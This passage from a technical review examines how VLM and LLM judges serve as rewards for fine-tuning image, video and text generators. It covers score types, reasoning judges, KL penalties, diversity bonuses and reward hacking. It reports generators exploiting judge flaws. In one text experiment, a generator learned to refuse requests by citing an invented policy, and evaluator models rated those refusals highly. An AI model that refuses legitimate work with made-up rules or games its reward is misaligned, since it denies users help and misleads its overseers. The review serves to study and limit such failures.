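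Luo and colleagues' dual-process method takes minutes to train per prompt, which they contrast with the hours that earlier reinforcement-learning methods took. But those methods trained one generator to handle many prompts, whereas the dual-process method has to train again for each prompt. At three minutes each, 1,000 prompts would take 50 GPU-hours. A fair comparison would run a value-only method on the same single-prompt task.

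### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive test would extend McAllister and colleagues' ablation. It would use one open generator and one open VLM, and the reward would be the log-odds of "Yes". Every version would receive the same reward:

1. A finite-difference update, which uses only reward values.
2. The same update with the true gradient at the finished picture.
3. Backpropagation through the last one to four denoising steps.
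4. A finished-output method such as Advantage Weighted Matching, in case finite differences are not the best value-only method.

The comparison should vary the number of pictures per update, perhaps from 16 to 1,024. Theory predicts that the gradient helps most with small batches and that its advantage shrinks as larger batches average out the noise in the other methods. Each version would need several random seeds and its own learning rate, chosen with the same number of tuning runs.

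The results should show quality against both pictures generated and GPU-hours, because the best method may differ between the two. For the second version, computing the gradient should add little time. In McAllister and colleagues' timings, decoding and judging 864 pictures took about 56 seconds. If the backward pass takes about as long, it adds roughly 4% to a round with 40 denoising steps and 13% to a round with 10. Its memory use is the bigger drawback, and could force smaller batches on a smaller GPU.

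Human raters, or a judge from a different family of models, should compare the fine-tuned generators at equal distance from the original generator. Otherwise a method could appear better just because it had optimized the reward more. The prompts should include some that the original generator almost never gets right. Log-odds still rank the failures on these prompts, so the test would show whether the gradient of the log-odds adds anything to that ranking.

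Repeating the value-only versions with a stronger closed judge would also be useful. Suppose that, with the open judge, the true gradient reaches the same quality as the value-only versions using a quarter of the pictures, but that the closed judge leads to a better final generator. Developers with little compute should then use the open judge's gradient, and those who care most about quality should pay for the closed judge.

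## Should the judge reason before it scores?

Developers can prompt a VLM or LLM judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict or to answer at once, and they can use either the score it prints or the expected score under its token probabilities as the reward. Reasoning may catch errors that a quick answer misses, but it makes the reward depend on randomly sampled text, blocks most of the gradient, and takes longer. Wang, Zang and colleagues report that UnifiedReward takes about one second to give a direct answer and about three with a brief explanation.

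### Four ways to score an edited picture

Edit-R1 is a training method for image editors, which change an existing picture according to an instruction such as "change the car to red". Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniWorld-V2*, introduced it and tested all four combinations of these choices. Their judge sees the original picture, the edited picture and the instruction, and rates the edit from 0 to 5. The token-probability version of the reward is the expected score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

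$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{5}k\;p(k\mid x,q,y).$$

Here $x$ is the pair of pictures, $q$ is the instruction with its scoring criteria, and $y$ is any reasoning the judge has already written.

Human annotators compared pairs of edits, and Li and colleagues measured how often each scoring method preferred the same edit as the annotators:

| Reward | No reasoning | Brief reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
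| Sampled score | 60.82% | 62.37% |
| Expected score | 74.74% | 63.40% |

Using the expected score adds 14 points when the judge doesn't reason first, but only one point when it does. Scoring by the probability of "Yes" to a yes-or-no question reached 67.01%, compared with 65.46% for UnifiedReward.

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 194, so the test probably used only 194 pairs, which would give each figure a standard error of 3 to 3.5 points. The direct expected score is clearly ahead, but the other three cells of the table are too close to rank. Ties may explain part of the gap, since two edits often get the same printed score and a tie can't match a human preference for one of them.

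### Why reasoning cancels the benefit

Expected scores help because they use the judge's uncertainty, and reasoning removes most of that uncertainty before the judge gives a score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this in LLMs that judge text. When GPT-4o scored single answers, the standard deviation of its score distribution was 10% of the scale without reasoning and 4% with it.

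Across four judges and several ways of asking, the mean of the distribution agreed with human preferences more often than the likeliest verdict did in 92 of 120 cases. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, a standard test of judges:

| Prompt | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Reasoning first | 69.6% | 72.7% |

Without reasoning, Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs, and its expected score was higher for the better answer in 69% of those pairs. Whether the judge reasoned first mattered less for GPT-4o, whose expected scores were 88.0% accurate without reasoning and 87.4% accurate with it.

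The same effect makes a reasoning judge noisier as a reward. Let $s$ be the printed score and $S(x,y)$ the expected score after reasoning $y$. For a fixed picture,

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid y)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_y\big(S(x,y)\big).$$

Reading the score from token probabilities removes the variance that remains after the judge has written its reasoning, $\mathrm{Var}(s\mid y)$, but the score can still vary from one piece of reasoning to another.

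Suppose a judge that answers directly is evenly split between 3 and 4. Its expected score is 3.5 every time. Suppose instead that it reasons first, finds a fault half the time, and ends up 95% sure of 3 if it found one and 95% sure of 4 if it didn't. Its expected score is then either 3.05 or 3.95, with a standard deviation of 0.45, barely less than the 0.50 from using the printed score. The trainer would have to average the expected scores from about 20 separate rounds of reasoning to reduce the standard deviation to 0.10.

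Li and colleagues explain their result differently. They think a judge that writes first relies too much on its own text and too little on small visual details. Averaging over many pieces of reasoning would help tell the two explanations apart, because it would restore the lost spread but not correct a consistent bias.

*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that expected scores can separate outputs whose most likely scores are equal. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from the distribution usually beat single decoded scores. However, the best range of scores varied between judges and datasets, so Edit-R1's scale of 0 to 5 may not be best elsewhere.

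### Training an image editor on direct scores

Edit-R1 trains on the direct expected score with DiffusionNFT. On ImgEdit, a benchmark of editing tasks, it raised the score of the open editor FLUX.1-Kontext [Dev] from 3.71 to 4.02, slightly above the 4.00 of the closed Pro version. Scores improved most for removing objects, from 3.09 to 3.91, and barely changed for adding them. The score of Qwen-Image-Edit, a stronger editor, rose from 4.35 to 4.48.

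GPT-4.1 scored the benchmark, and it may share some of the training judge's preferences. Human raters also preferred the fine-tuned FLUX editor to the original, both for following instructions and for image quality. They preferred it to the Pro version overall, though they rated the Pro version's image quality slightly higher.

These gains show that direct expected scores work as a reward. Li and colleagues didn't train with the other three kinds of score and compared them only on agreement with people, so the gains don't show that those would have worked less well.

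### When fine differences are only noise

Suppose four edits all succeed and the judge's rewards are 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. Their group-relative advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training pushes the model away from one good edit and toward another over a difference of 0.02, which is a tenth of a point on the judge's scale. Printed scores would probably have been 5 for all four, giving no update.

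Edit-R1 discards a group if its mean reward is above 0.9 and the variance is below 0.05. If 0.05 really is a variance, the filter can discard a group that contains an obvious failure. For example, a group of 12 with eleven rewards of 0.99 and one of 0.30 has a mean of 0.93 and a variance of 0.036, so it would be discarded. If 0.05 is instead a standard deviation, as the filter's name ("Low-STD") suggests, the group stays, because its standard deviation is 0.19.

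The filter keeps groups of near-identical failures, although normalisation magnifies their differences just as much. This may be reasonable, since small differences between failures can be the only signal on a hard prompt. Adding the filter raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score on a second benchmark, GEdit-Bench, only from 7.74 to 7.76, too little to show that it helps. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the score more, from 7.66 to 7.74.

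Another solution, which DiffusionNFT allows, is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that were 0.2, the four successful edits would have advantages of −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05, and the group would hardly affect the weights.

### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning helps more when the judge has been trained to reason. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge, UnifiedReward-Think, in three stages. They first trained it to imitate a small set of GPT-4o's explanations, then trained it on its own explanations that had led to correct verdicts, and finally used GRPO on the examples it had got wrong. Long reasoning made its verdicts more accurate.

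What the judge writes also matters. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *VL-GENRM*, trained a VLM with seven billion parameters to check answers to questions about images. These are its accuracies on VLRewardBench, a test of such judges:

| What the judge writes before its verdict | All questions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| A description of the picture | 57.0% | 60.4% |
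| A critique of the answer | 70.9% | 78.5% |

Describing the picture first made the judge much worse, probably because mistakes in the description carried over into the verdict. Critiquing the answer first helped, mostly on questions that require reasoning, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 62.3%. After further training on its own best critiques, the judge reached 72.3% overall and 82.4% on hallucinations. But on general questions it scored 54.6%, compared with 63.9% for a judge trained to give a direct yes-or-no probability.

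Reasoning also helps small judges rank pairs of answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for judging, on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences. It ranked pairs correctly 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Scoring each answer separately without reasoning raised its accuracy to 81.6%.

### Reasoning judges as rewards

These results all measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. Training is a harder test because it keeps changing the generator's outputs to increase the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on language models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the scores of a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, some directly and some after reasoning. They then trained a generator against each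 judge with GRPO, using the judge's expected score as the reward, and scored the generator's outputs with gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Generator's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, direct, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
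| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell late in training |

The direct judge with a rubric agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than either successful reasoning judge did, yet it failed as a reward. Agreement on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will work in training. Edit-R1's comparison measured only agreement, so this result weakens its case for direct scoring.

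However, the rising scores didn't mean better answers. The Llama 3.1 8B generator trained with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse requests by citing an invented policy that forbade them, and gpt-oss-120b rated these refusals highly. The experiment shows that a reasoning judge can train a generator to score well with the model whose reasoning the judge imitates, but not that people would prefer the generator's answers.

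The benefit also depended on long reasoning. Eight-billion-parameter judges that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens reached agreements of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. The generator trained with the longest-reasoning judge received the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b. So that the reasoning judge could keep up with training, Liu, Yu and colleagues ran it on 32 GPUs, as many as they used to train the generator.

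### Explanations written in advance

Explanations can also help a judge that doesn't reason before scoring. *Diffusion-DRF*, whose judge rates how well a video fits reference answers fixed in advance, tested several versions of those answers:

| Reference answer | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 53.30 |
| Yes or no, then a short explanation | 55.38 |
| Short explanation, then yes or no | 55.24 |
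| Yes or no, with an explanation from another example | 52.47 |
| Long step-by-step explanation | 54.85, falling to 51.89 |

The explanation helps just as much when it comes after the yes-or-no answer, where it can't influence that answer, so the gain must come from the extra detail in the target. More words alone don't account for it, because explanations taken from other examples produced a worse generator than yes-or-no answers did.

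In *Diffusion-DRF*, training with long explanations collapsed earlier than training with short ones. The score was 54.85 after 2,000 steps but fell to 51.89 by 3,000. The paper attributes this to the many words in long explanations that have little to do with the video, which dilute the useful part of the gradient.

A judge can also learn from written reasoning but give its score without writing any. UnifiedReward-Think beat earlier judges even when it answered directly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained their robot-progress judge on reasoning followed by a score, but in use it returns only the score. Of their three judges, it gave the largest improvement in simulated robot tasks, ahead of the one that writes a short comparison first. The judges also differ in what they measure, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. RewardDance's judges learned from explanations too. This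 training keeps the judge fast and its gradient usable, but developers lose the convenience of an off-the-shelf model.

### Comparing outputs in pairs

Another option is to have the judge compare outputs directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, turn such comparisons into a reward for GRPO. For a group of $G$ pictures, the reward for picture $i$ is its win rate against the others:

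$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[x_i\succ x_j],$$

where $x_i\succ x_j$ means that the judge prefers picture $i$ to picture $j$.

Researchers fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev twice, once with win rates and once with separate scores from UnifiedReward. On their own benchmark, UniGenBench, the original generator scored 61.30, the version trained on separate scores 63.62, and the version trained on win rates 69.46. On prompts involving logical relationships, the version trained on separate scores got 32.05 and the one trained on win rates got 44.09. The advantage of win rates was smaller on T2I-CompBench, which other researchers built, at 51.85 compared with 50.20 for separate scores. Training on separate scores also made the pictures unnaturally dark, while training on win rates did not.

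But the two versions had different judges. UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before its verdict, made the pairwise comparisons, while the older UnifiedReward gave the separate scores. The gain could come from the comparisons, the reasoning or the better judge.

Win rates alone don't solve the problem of near-ties either. If a judge consistently ranks four almost equally good pictures, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These are about as large as the advantages from scores of 0.95 to 0.97. Win rates are better only if the ranking is more reliable than the small differences between scores, so a filter or a "tie" option would still be useful.

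Comparisons also take more compute. A group of eight answers needs eight separate scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a judge that scores one answer at a time.

### Choosing for a particular task

For image generation and editing with an off-the-shelf VLM, the evidence favours taking the expected score directly, without reasoning first. Most of the relevant faults are visible without step-by-step reasoning, and Edit-R1 shows that this reward works in training. A trainer who wants to backpropagate through the judge has even more reason to skip sampled reasoning. For video, fixed explanations are worth adding if matching real videos are available.

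Reasoning is more useful when the judge must check a claim or follow an argument, as with long text answers and questions about images. The judge should critique the output instead of describing it, and training it to do so seems to matter more than prompting it to reason. The trainer can still read the final score from token probabilities, but the gain is likely to be small.

Pairwise comparison suits groups of outputs that are similar and hard to score reliably one at a time, provided the judge is accurate enough and the budget allows it. In all of these cases, it would be better to choose a judge by doing a short training run with each candidate and having people check the results than by measuring agreement on a fixed test set.

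## How training exploits the judge, and what limits it

Reward hacking happens both with and without the reward gradient, but researchers disagree about which makes it worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that methods that use the gradient, such as ReFL and DRaFT, are more prone to it because the gradient leads them directly to the judge's weaknesses. McAllister and colleagues worry more about black-box policy gradients, whose noisy updates also change the generator in ways the reward doesn't measure.

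For a smooth reward, the pathwise and score-function estimators have the same average, so with unlimited samples both would move the generator toward anything that raises the expected reward, including a flaw in the judge. With limited samples, training can reach the flaw sooner with one than with the other. Suppose a faint texture raises the judge's score and appears in one picture out of 10,000. A black-box method that generates 864 pictures per round would produce it about once every 12 rounds. The reward gradient can point toward the texture from the first picture, even if no picture contains it yet. Following that gradient can produce a generator like Clark and colleagues', which learned to put cat-like textures on other animals.

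McAllister and colleagues are concerned that reward training lets any aspect of a picture that doesn't affect the reward drift, whereas in pretraining every aspect affects the loss. Suppose each update moves the weights 1 unit in the direction that raises the reward and 10 units in a random direction. After 100 updates, the useful movements add up to 100 units. The random ones partly cancel, but still leave the weights about $10\times\sqrt{100}=100$ units off course. If each random movement were only 2 units, the drift would be about 20 units. Making the updates less noisy doesn't remove the effect of a flaw in the judge, because the flaw pushes the weights in the same direction every time.

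### What appeared in practice

| Reward | Did training use its gradient? | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's descriptions, for prompts asking for a number of animals (Black and colleagues) | No | Garbled writing that resembled the number |
| Large JPEG files (Black and colleagues) | No | Noise with no recognisable subject |
| PickScore plus a VLM's "Yes" score, with Flow-GRPO (McAllister and colleagues) | No | Changing styles and grid patterns |
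| The same reward, with finite differences (McAllister and colleagues) | No | Over-saturated colours and less variety |
| HPS, a learned preference score (Hong and colleagues) | No | Over-saturated colours and distorted objects |
| Object detector (Hong and colleagues) | No | Simplified scenes and distorted objects |
| PickScore, for video (*Diffusion-DRF*) | Yes | Styles nobody requested and much less variety |

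In the first case, the generator wrote "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. LLaVA can read text in pictures, and writing something like the number was apparently easier than drawing the right number of animals.

McAllister and colleagues' runs only partly support their argument about noise. With Flow-GRPO, strong horizontal stripes covered almost every picture at round 830 and had vanished five rounds later. At rounds 670 and 1,000, most prompts produced simple cartoons. Their own, less noisy method never produced the stripes, but its pictures looked best at around round 200, and with much more training the colours became steadily more saturated and the pictures less varied. At the same reward, both methods had lost about the same amount of variety. None of the runs used a KL penalty, which would probably have reduced these problems.

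When *Diffusion-DRF* trained the same video generator on the gradients of different judges, the choice of judge strongly affected the results. The original generator scored 58.6 for diversity on VBench-2.0. Training through PickScore lowered this to 29.5 and training through VideoAlign lowered it to 52.4, while Diffusion-DRF's detailed questions and reference answers raised it to 64.4. The overall score fell early with PickScore, while with VideoAlign it rose and then gradually declined. Training with Diffusion-DRF produced its best checkpoint at step 1,500 but also collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

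Black-box methods also differ widely in how much variety they preserve. Passaro, Lee and colleagues measured the average perceptual difference between pictures for the same prompt in generators that had reached about 0.95 on GenEval. The original generator scored 0.302, compared with 0.155 for Flow-GRPO, 0.109 for DiffusionNFT and 0.095 for Advantage Weighted Matching, although each figure comes from a single checkpoint.

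None of these experiments compares reward hacking with and without the gradient for the same judge at the same reward level. McAllister and colleagues' ablation with the true gradient comes close, but its published scores measure only how well pictures match their prompts. It is plausible that training finds a judge's flaws faster with the gradient, but there is much stronger evidence that the choice of judge matters.

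### New abilities or more reliable ones?

When a higher reward reflects a real improvement, the generator may have learned to make pictures it could not make before, or it may just make good pictures more often. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, separated the two by giving the original generator more attempts. If it succeeds 20% of the time on a prompt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. Training that raises the single-attempt success rate to 83% then does no better than generating eight pictures with the original generator and letting the judge pick the best.

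One test used 553 GenEval prompts outside the training set to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO training, with 32 pictures per prompt. A picture counted as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of objects, which is stricter than GenEval's usual rule.

| Skill | Correct in one attempt, before and after | Correct at least once in 32, before and after | Original attempts needed to match one trained attempt |
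|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50%, 95% | 99%, 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55%, 94% | 99%, 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71%, 89% | 96%, 97% | 5 |
| Colours on two objects | 37%, 79% | 90%, 98% | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 16%, 94% | 69%, 100% | More than 128 |

For the first four skills, training mainly made existing abilities more reliable. Generating eight pictures with the original model and choosing among them with the same detector recovered 90% of the gain outside spatial relations, but only 41% of the gain on spatial relations.

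Spatial relations improved in a different way. The original generator failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the spatial prompts, and the trained one got those right 93% of the time. The original could often draw the objects, but when it drew both objects for a spatial prompt, they were in the right places 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training.

The generator can't learn to arrange objects from a group of pictures that all arrange them wrongly. Zhang and Liu's explanation for why it can still improve on such prompts is that many prompts fail for the same reason, so successes on some change shared weights in a way that helps the others. Black and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the dolphin on a bike.

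Zhang and Liu also trained a generator only on spatial prompts to see which kind of improvement came first. After 26,000 pictures, it did about as well as the original generator would have with one or two extra attempts. After 78,000, its success rate on prompts that the original had never solved was 45% if both objects had appeared in training, but 14% if neither had. An early rise in reward is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

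Training clearly made correct arrangements far more common by the detector's standard, but it is less clear whether it created any new ability. When Zhang and Liu gave the original generator 128 attempts, it solved 20 of the 31 spatial prompts at least once. The same detector scored the pictures and supplied the training reward, and no person checked the results.

Training also made the pictures less varied. The average difference between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. For prompts about spatial relations, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22, and the trained generator tended to repeat one layout. Some of this loss is harmless, because wrong pictures can differ in many ways and the measure counts those differences as variety. But the ideal distribution for a KL-penalised reward would keep all the variety among correct pictures, and these generators lost some of it.

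### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

A KL penalty discourages pictures that the original generator rarely produced, whether they are correct or merely fool the judge. A strong penalty therefore keeps an exploit rare only if the original generator rarely produced it. Suppose the original generator draws the right number of turtles ten times as often as it writes the number, and the judge gives both pictures the same reward. The ideal distribution multiplies both probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so correct drawings remain ten times as common. Now suppose the judge gives the correct drawing 0.6 and the written number 1.0. At $\beta=0.2$, the written number becomes $0.1\times e^{0.4/0.2}\approx0.74$ times as common as the correct drawing. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.1$, it becomes about 5.5 times as common.

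Zhang and Liu compared two public Flow-GRPO checkpoints, one trained with the penalty and one without. Their success rates were almost the same, 91% with the penalty and 92% without it. But all the pictures from the checkpoint trained without the penalty had the same pale background, and different starting noises led to nearly identical compositions. Its success rate also fell by more than ten percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the other checkpoint.

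The penalty can also preserve behaviour that the judge marks as wrong. The original generator drew "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and rejected. The generator kept drawing toys when trained with the penalty, but when trained without it, drew an animal and passed every time. A person might have accepted either picture, so the higher reward here doesn't clearly mean a better generator.

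A stronger penalty preserves more diversity, but it can also keep the generator from reaching a high score. Passaro, Lee and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, $\beta$, in Reinforce Adjoint Matching, a black-box method that trains on finished pictures. As they raised $\beta$ from 1 to 3, the diversity of generators with a GenEval score of 0.95 rose from 0.163 to 0.184. At $\beta=4$, the generator never reached 0.95. McAllister and colleagues also found that the penalty preserved diversity but lowered scores for prompt matching and human preference. For text, Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out because it didn't improve results.

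Stopping early is a simpler alternative. Black and colleagues looked through their checkpoints and chose the last one before the pictures deteriorated. They cited earlier work suggesting that a KL penalty may work no better in practice. But the reward may keep rising as the pictures get worse, so deciding when to stop requires a second measure or a person's judgment.

### Rewarding variety directly

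In practice, the KL penalty for a flow model restricts how the generator makes each picture, and only indirectly the range of pictures it makes. Passaro, Lee and colleagues therefore add a bonus that depends on the other pictures:

$$r_{\text{dist}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\|x-x'\|^b\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\|x-y\|^b\big],\qquad 0<b<2.$$

The first term favours pictures that differ from the generator's other current pictures, and the second favours pictures close to those the original generator made. The bonus measures distances between compressed pictures, so it needs no additional network.

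Suppose a picture is one number, the original generator produces 0 and 10 equally often, and the fine-tuned one now produces almost only 10. With $b=1$, a picture at 0 has an average distance of about 10 from the current pictures and 5 from the original ones, so its bonus is about $10-5=5$. A picture at 10 has average distances of about 0 and 5, so its bonus is about $0-5=-5$. Training then moves the generator back toward producing 0, provided it still does so occasionally.

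At a GenEval score of 0.96, the best generator with only a KL penalty had a diversity of 0.174. Adding this bonus raised it to 0.196. A different bonus, which directly rewards perceptual differences within a group, raised it to 0.225. In the task of writing words on signs, a third version reduced drift from the original generator by up to 12%. The bonuses added 3% to 9% to the time per training step.

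This is good evidence that training with the KL penalty alone loses more variety than necessary, though even the best result is well below the original 0.302. The bonus doesn't correct the judge. It can preserve biases in the original generator, and varied pictures can still share a mistake. Passaro, Lee and colleagues tested the bonus with a detector and a text reader, but not with a VLM that answers questions.

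### Several rewards, and judges that change

Using several rewards makes it harder to raise the total by exploiting one of them, as long as they have different weaknesses. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B on HPS, its preference and aesthetic scores rose, but it placed fewer of the requested objects correctly. Training on a detector had the opposite effect. Combining the two gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still over-saturated.

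All of Hong and colleagues' rewards also led to duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and objects that merged into each other. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such faults. The table counts a tie as half right.

| Judge | Preferred the picture without faults | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| Object detector | 58% | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
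| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| Judge built to find these faults | 80% | 2 |

Adding up rewards that all miss the same fault won't penalise it. The last judge in the table is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is asked whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. The reward is the probability that it answers "no". Hong and colleagues refined the question automatically on a small set of labelled pictures. Adding this reward to HPS and the detector raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.48 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52. Part of the earlier, higher aesthetic score probably came from over-saturation, which training with the added reward reduced.

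The way the judge is questioned also matters. McAllister and colleagues got better results by asking a VLM separate questions and adding up the scores than by putting several criteria into one question, where the easiest criterion tended to dominate. Diffusion-DRF likewise worked best when it used all three of its question types. Neither approach fully prevents exploitation, since Diffusion-DRF eventually collapsed and Flow-GRPO's stripes appeared with a combined reward.

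Another option is to update the judge when someone finds a flaw. Refitting a surrogate is not enough, because it leaves the judge's own mistakes in place. Hong and colleagues' additional judge shows that a few examples can help once people know what the fault looks like. But an update can also fail. After preliminary runs produced answers that exploited the judge to get high scores, Liu, Yu and colleagues added an instruction and formatting safeguards to its prompt, but the generator still learned to exploit the judge in the main experiment.

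Developers can also screen a judge for flaws before training. To support this, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which known flaws in LLM judges a generator learns to exploit. This should help developers fix the flaws that matter most, but the paper examines only previously published flaws, so a generator may still find a new one.

### Why a similar evaluator can miss the problem

Suppose training raises the judge's score by 10 points. Four points come from better pictures, two from a flaw that only this judge has, and four from a flaw it shares with the evaluator. The evaluator's score then rises by 8 points, which looks like strong confirmation, but the real improvement is only 4. A second evaluator with the same flaw would give the same misleading result.

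This kind of check both succeeded and failed in Liu, Yu and colleagues' text experiments. It revealed the problem when the training judge answered directly, because that judge's scores kept rising while those from gpt-oss-120b, the larger model used for evaluation, began to fall.

When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the evaluator gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to the generator's invented refusals, and a second evaluator also missed the problem. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. On its creative-writing part, the Llama 3.1 8B generator won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. The researchers found the strategy by reading the answers.

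A measure other than the training reward can still catch some problems with little extra work. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and evaluated it with an aesthetic score, which started to fall within 25,000 reward queries for the prompt "four wolves in the park". Passaro, Lee and colleagues were more careful about independence, and didn't count an improvement on a measure of variety or drift as a win if the measure and the bonus used related networks.

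Evaluators that score one picture at a time also can't detect a loss of variety. If a generator makes the same attractive picture from every starting noise, each copy can get a high score. Detecting the loss requires comparing many pictures for the same prompt with each other and with the original generator's pictures.

People are the most independent evaluators available, but they too evaluate only what they are asked about. In Diffusion-DRF's human study, raters who had a preference chose the fine-tuned generator's video 63.0% of the time, and VideoAlign did so 59.9% of the time. This agreement suggests that prompt matching did improve. But the raters judged only how well each video matched its prompt, so the study provides little evidence about visual quality or variety. The timing of a check also matters, since a person who looked only at round 835 of McAllister and colleagues' Flow-GRPO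 run would have missed the stripes at round 830.
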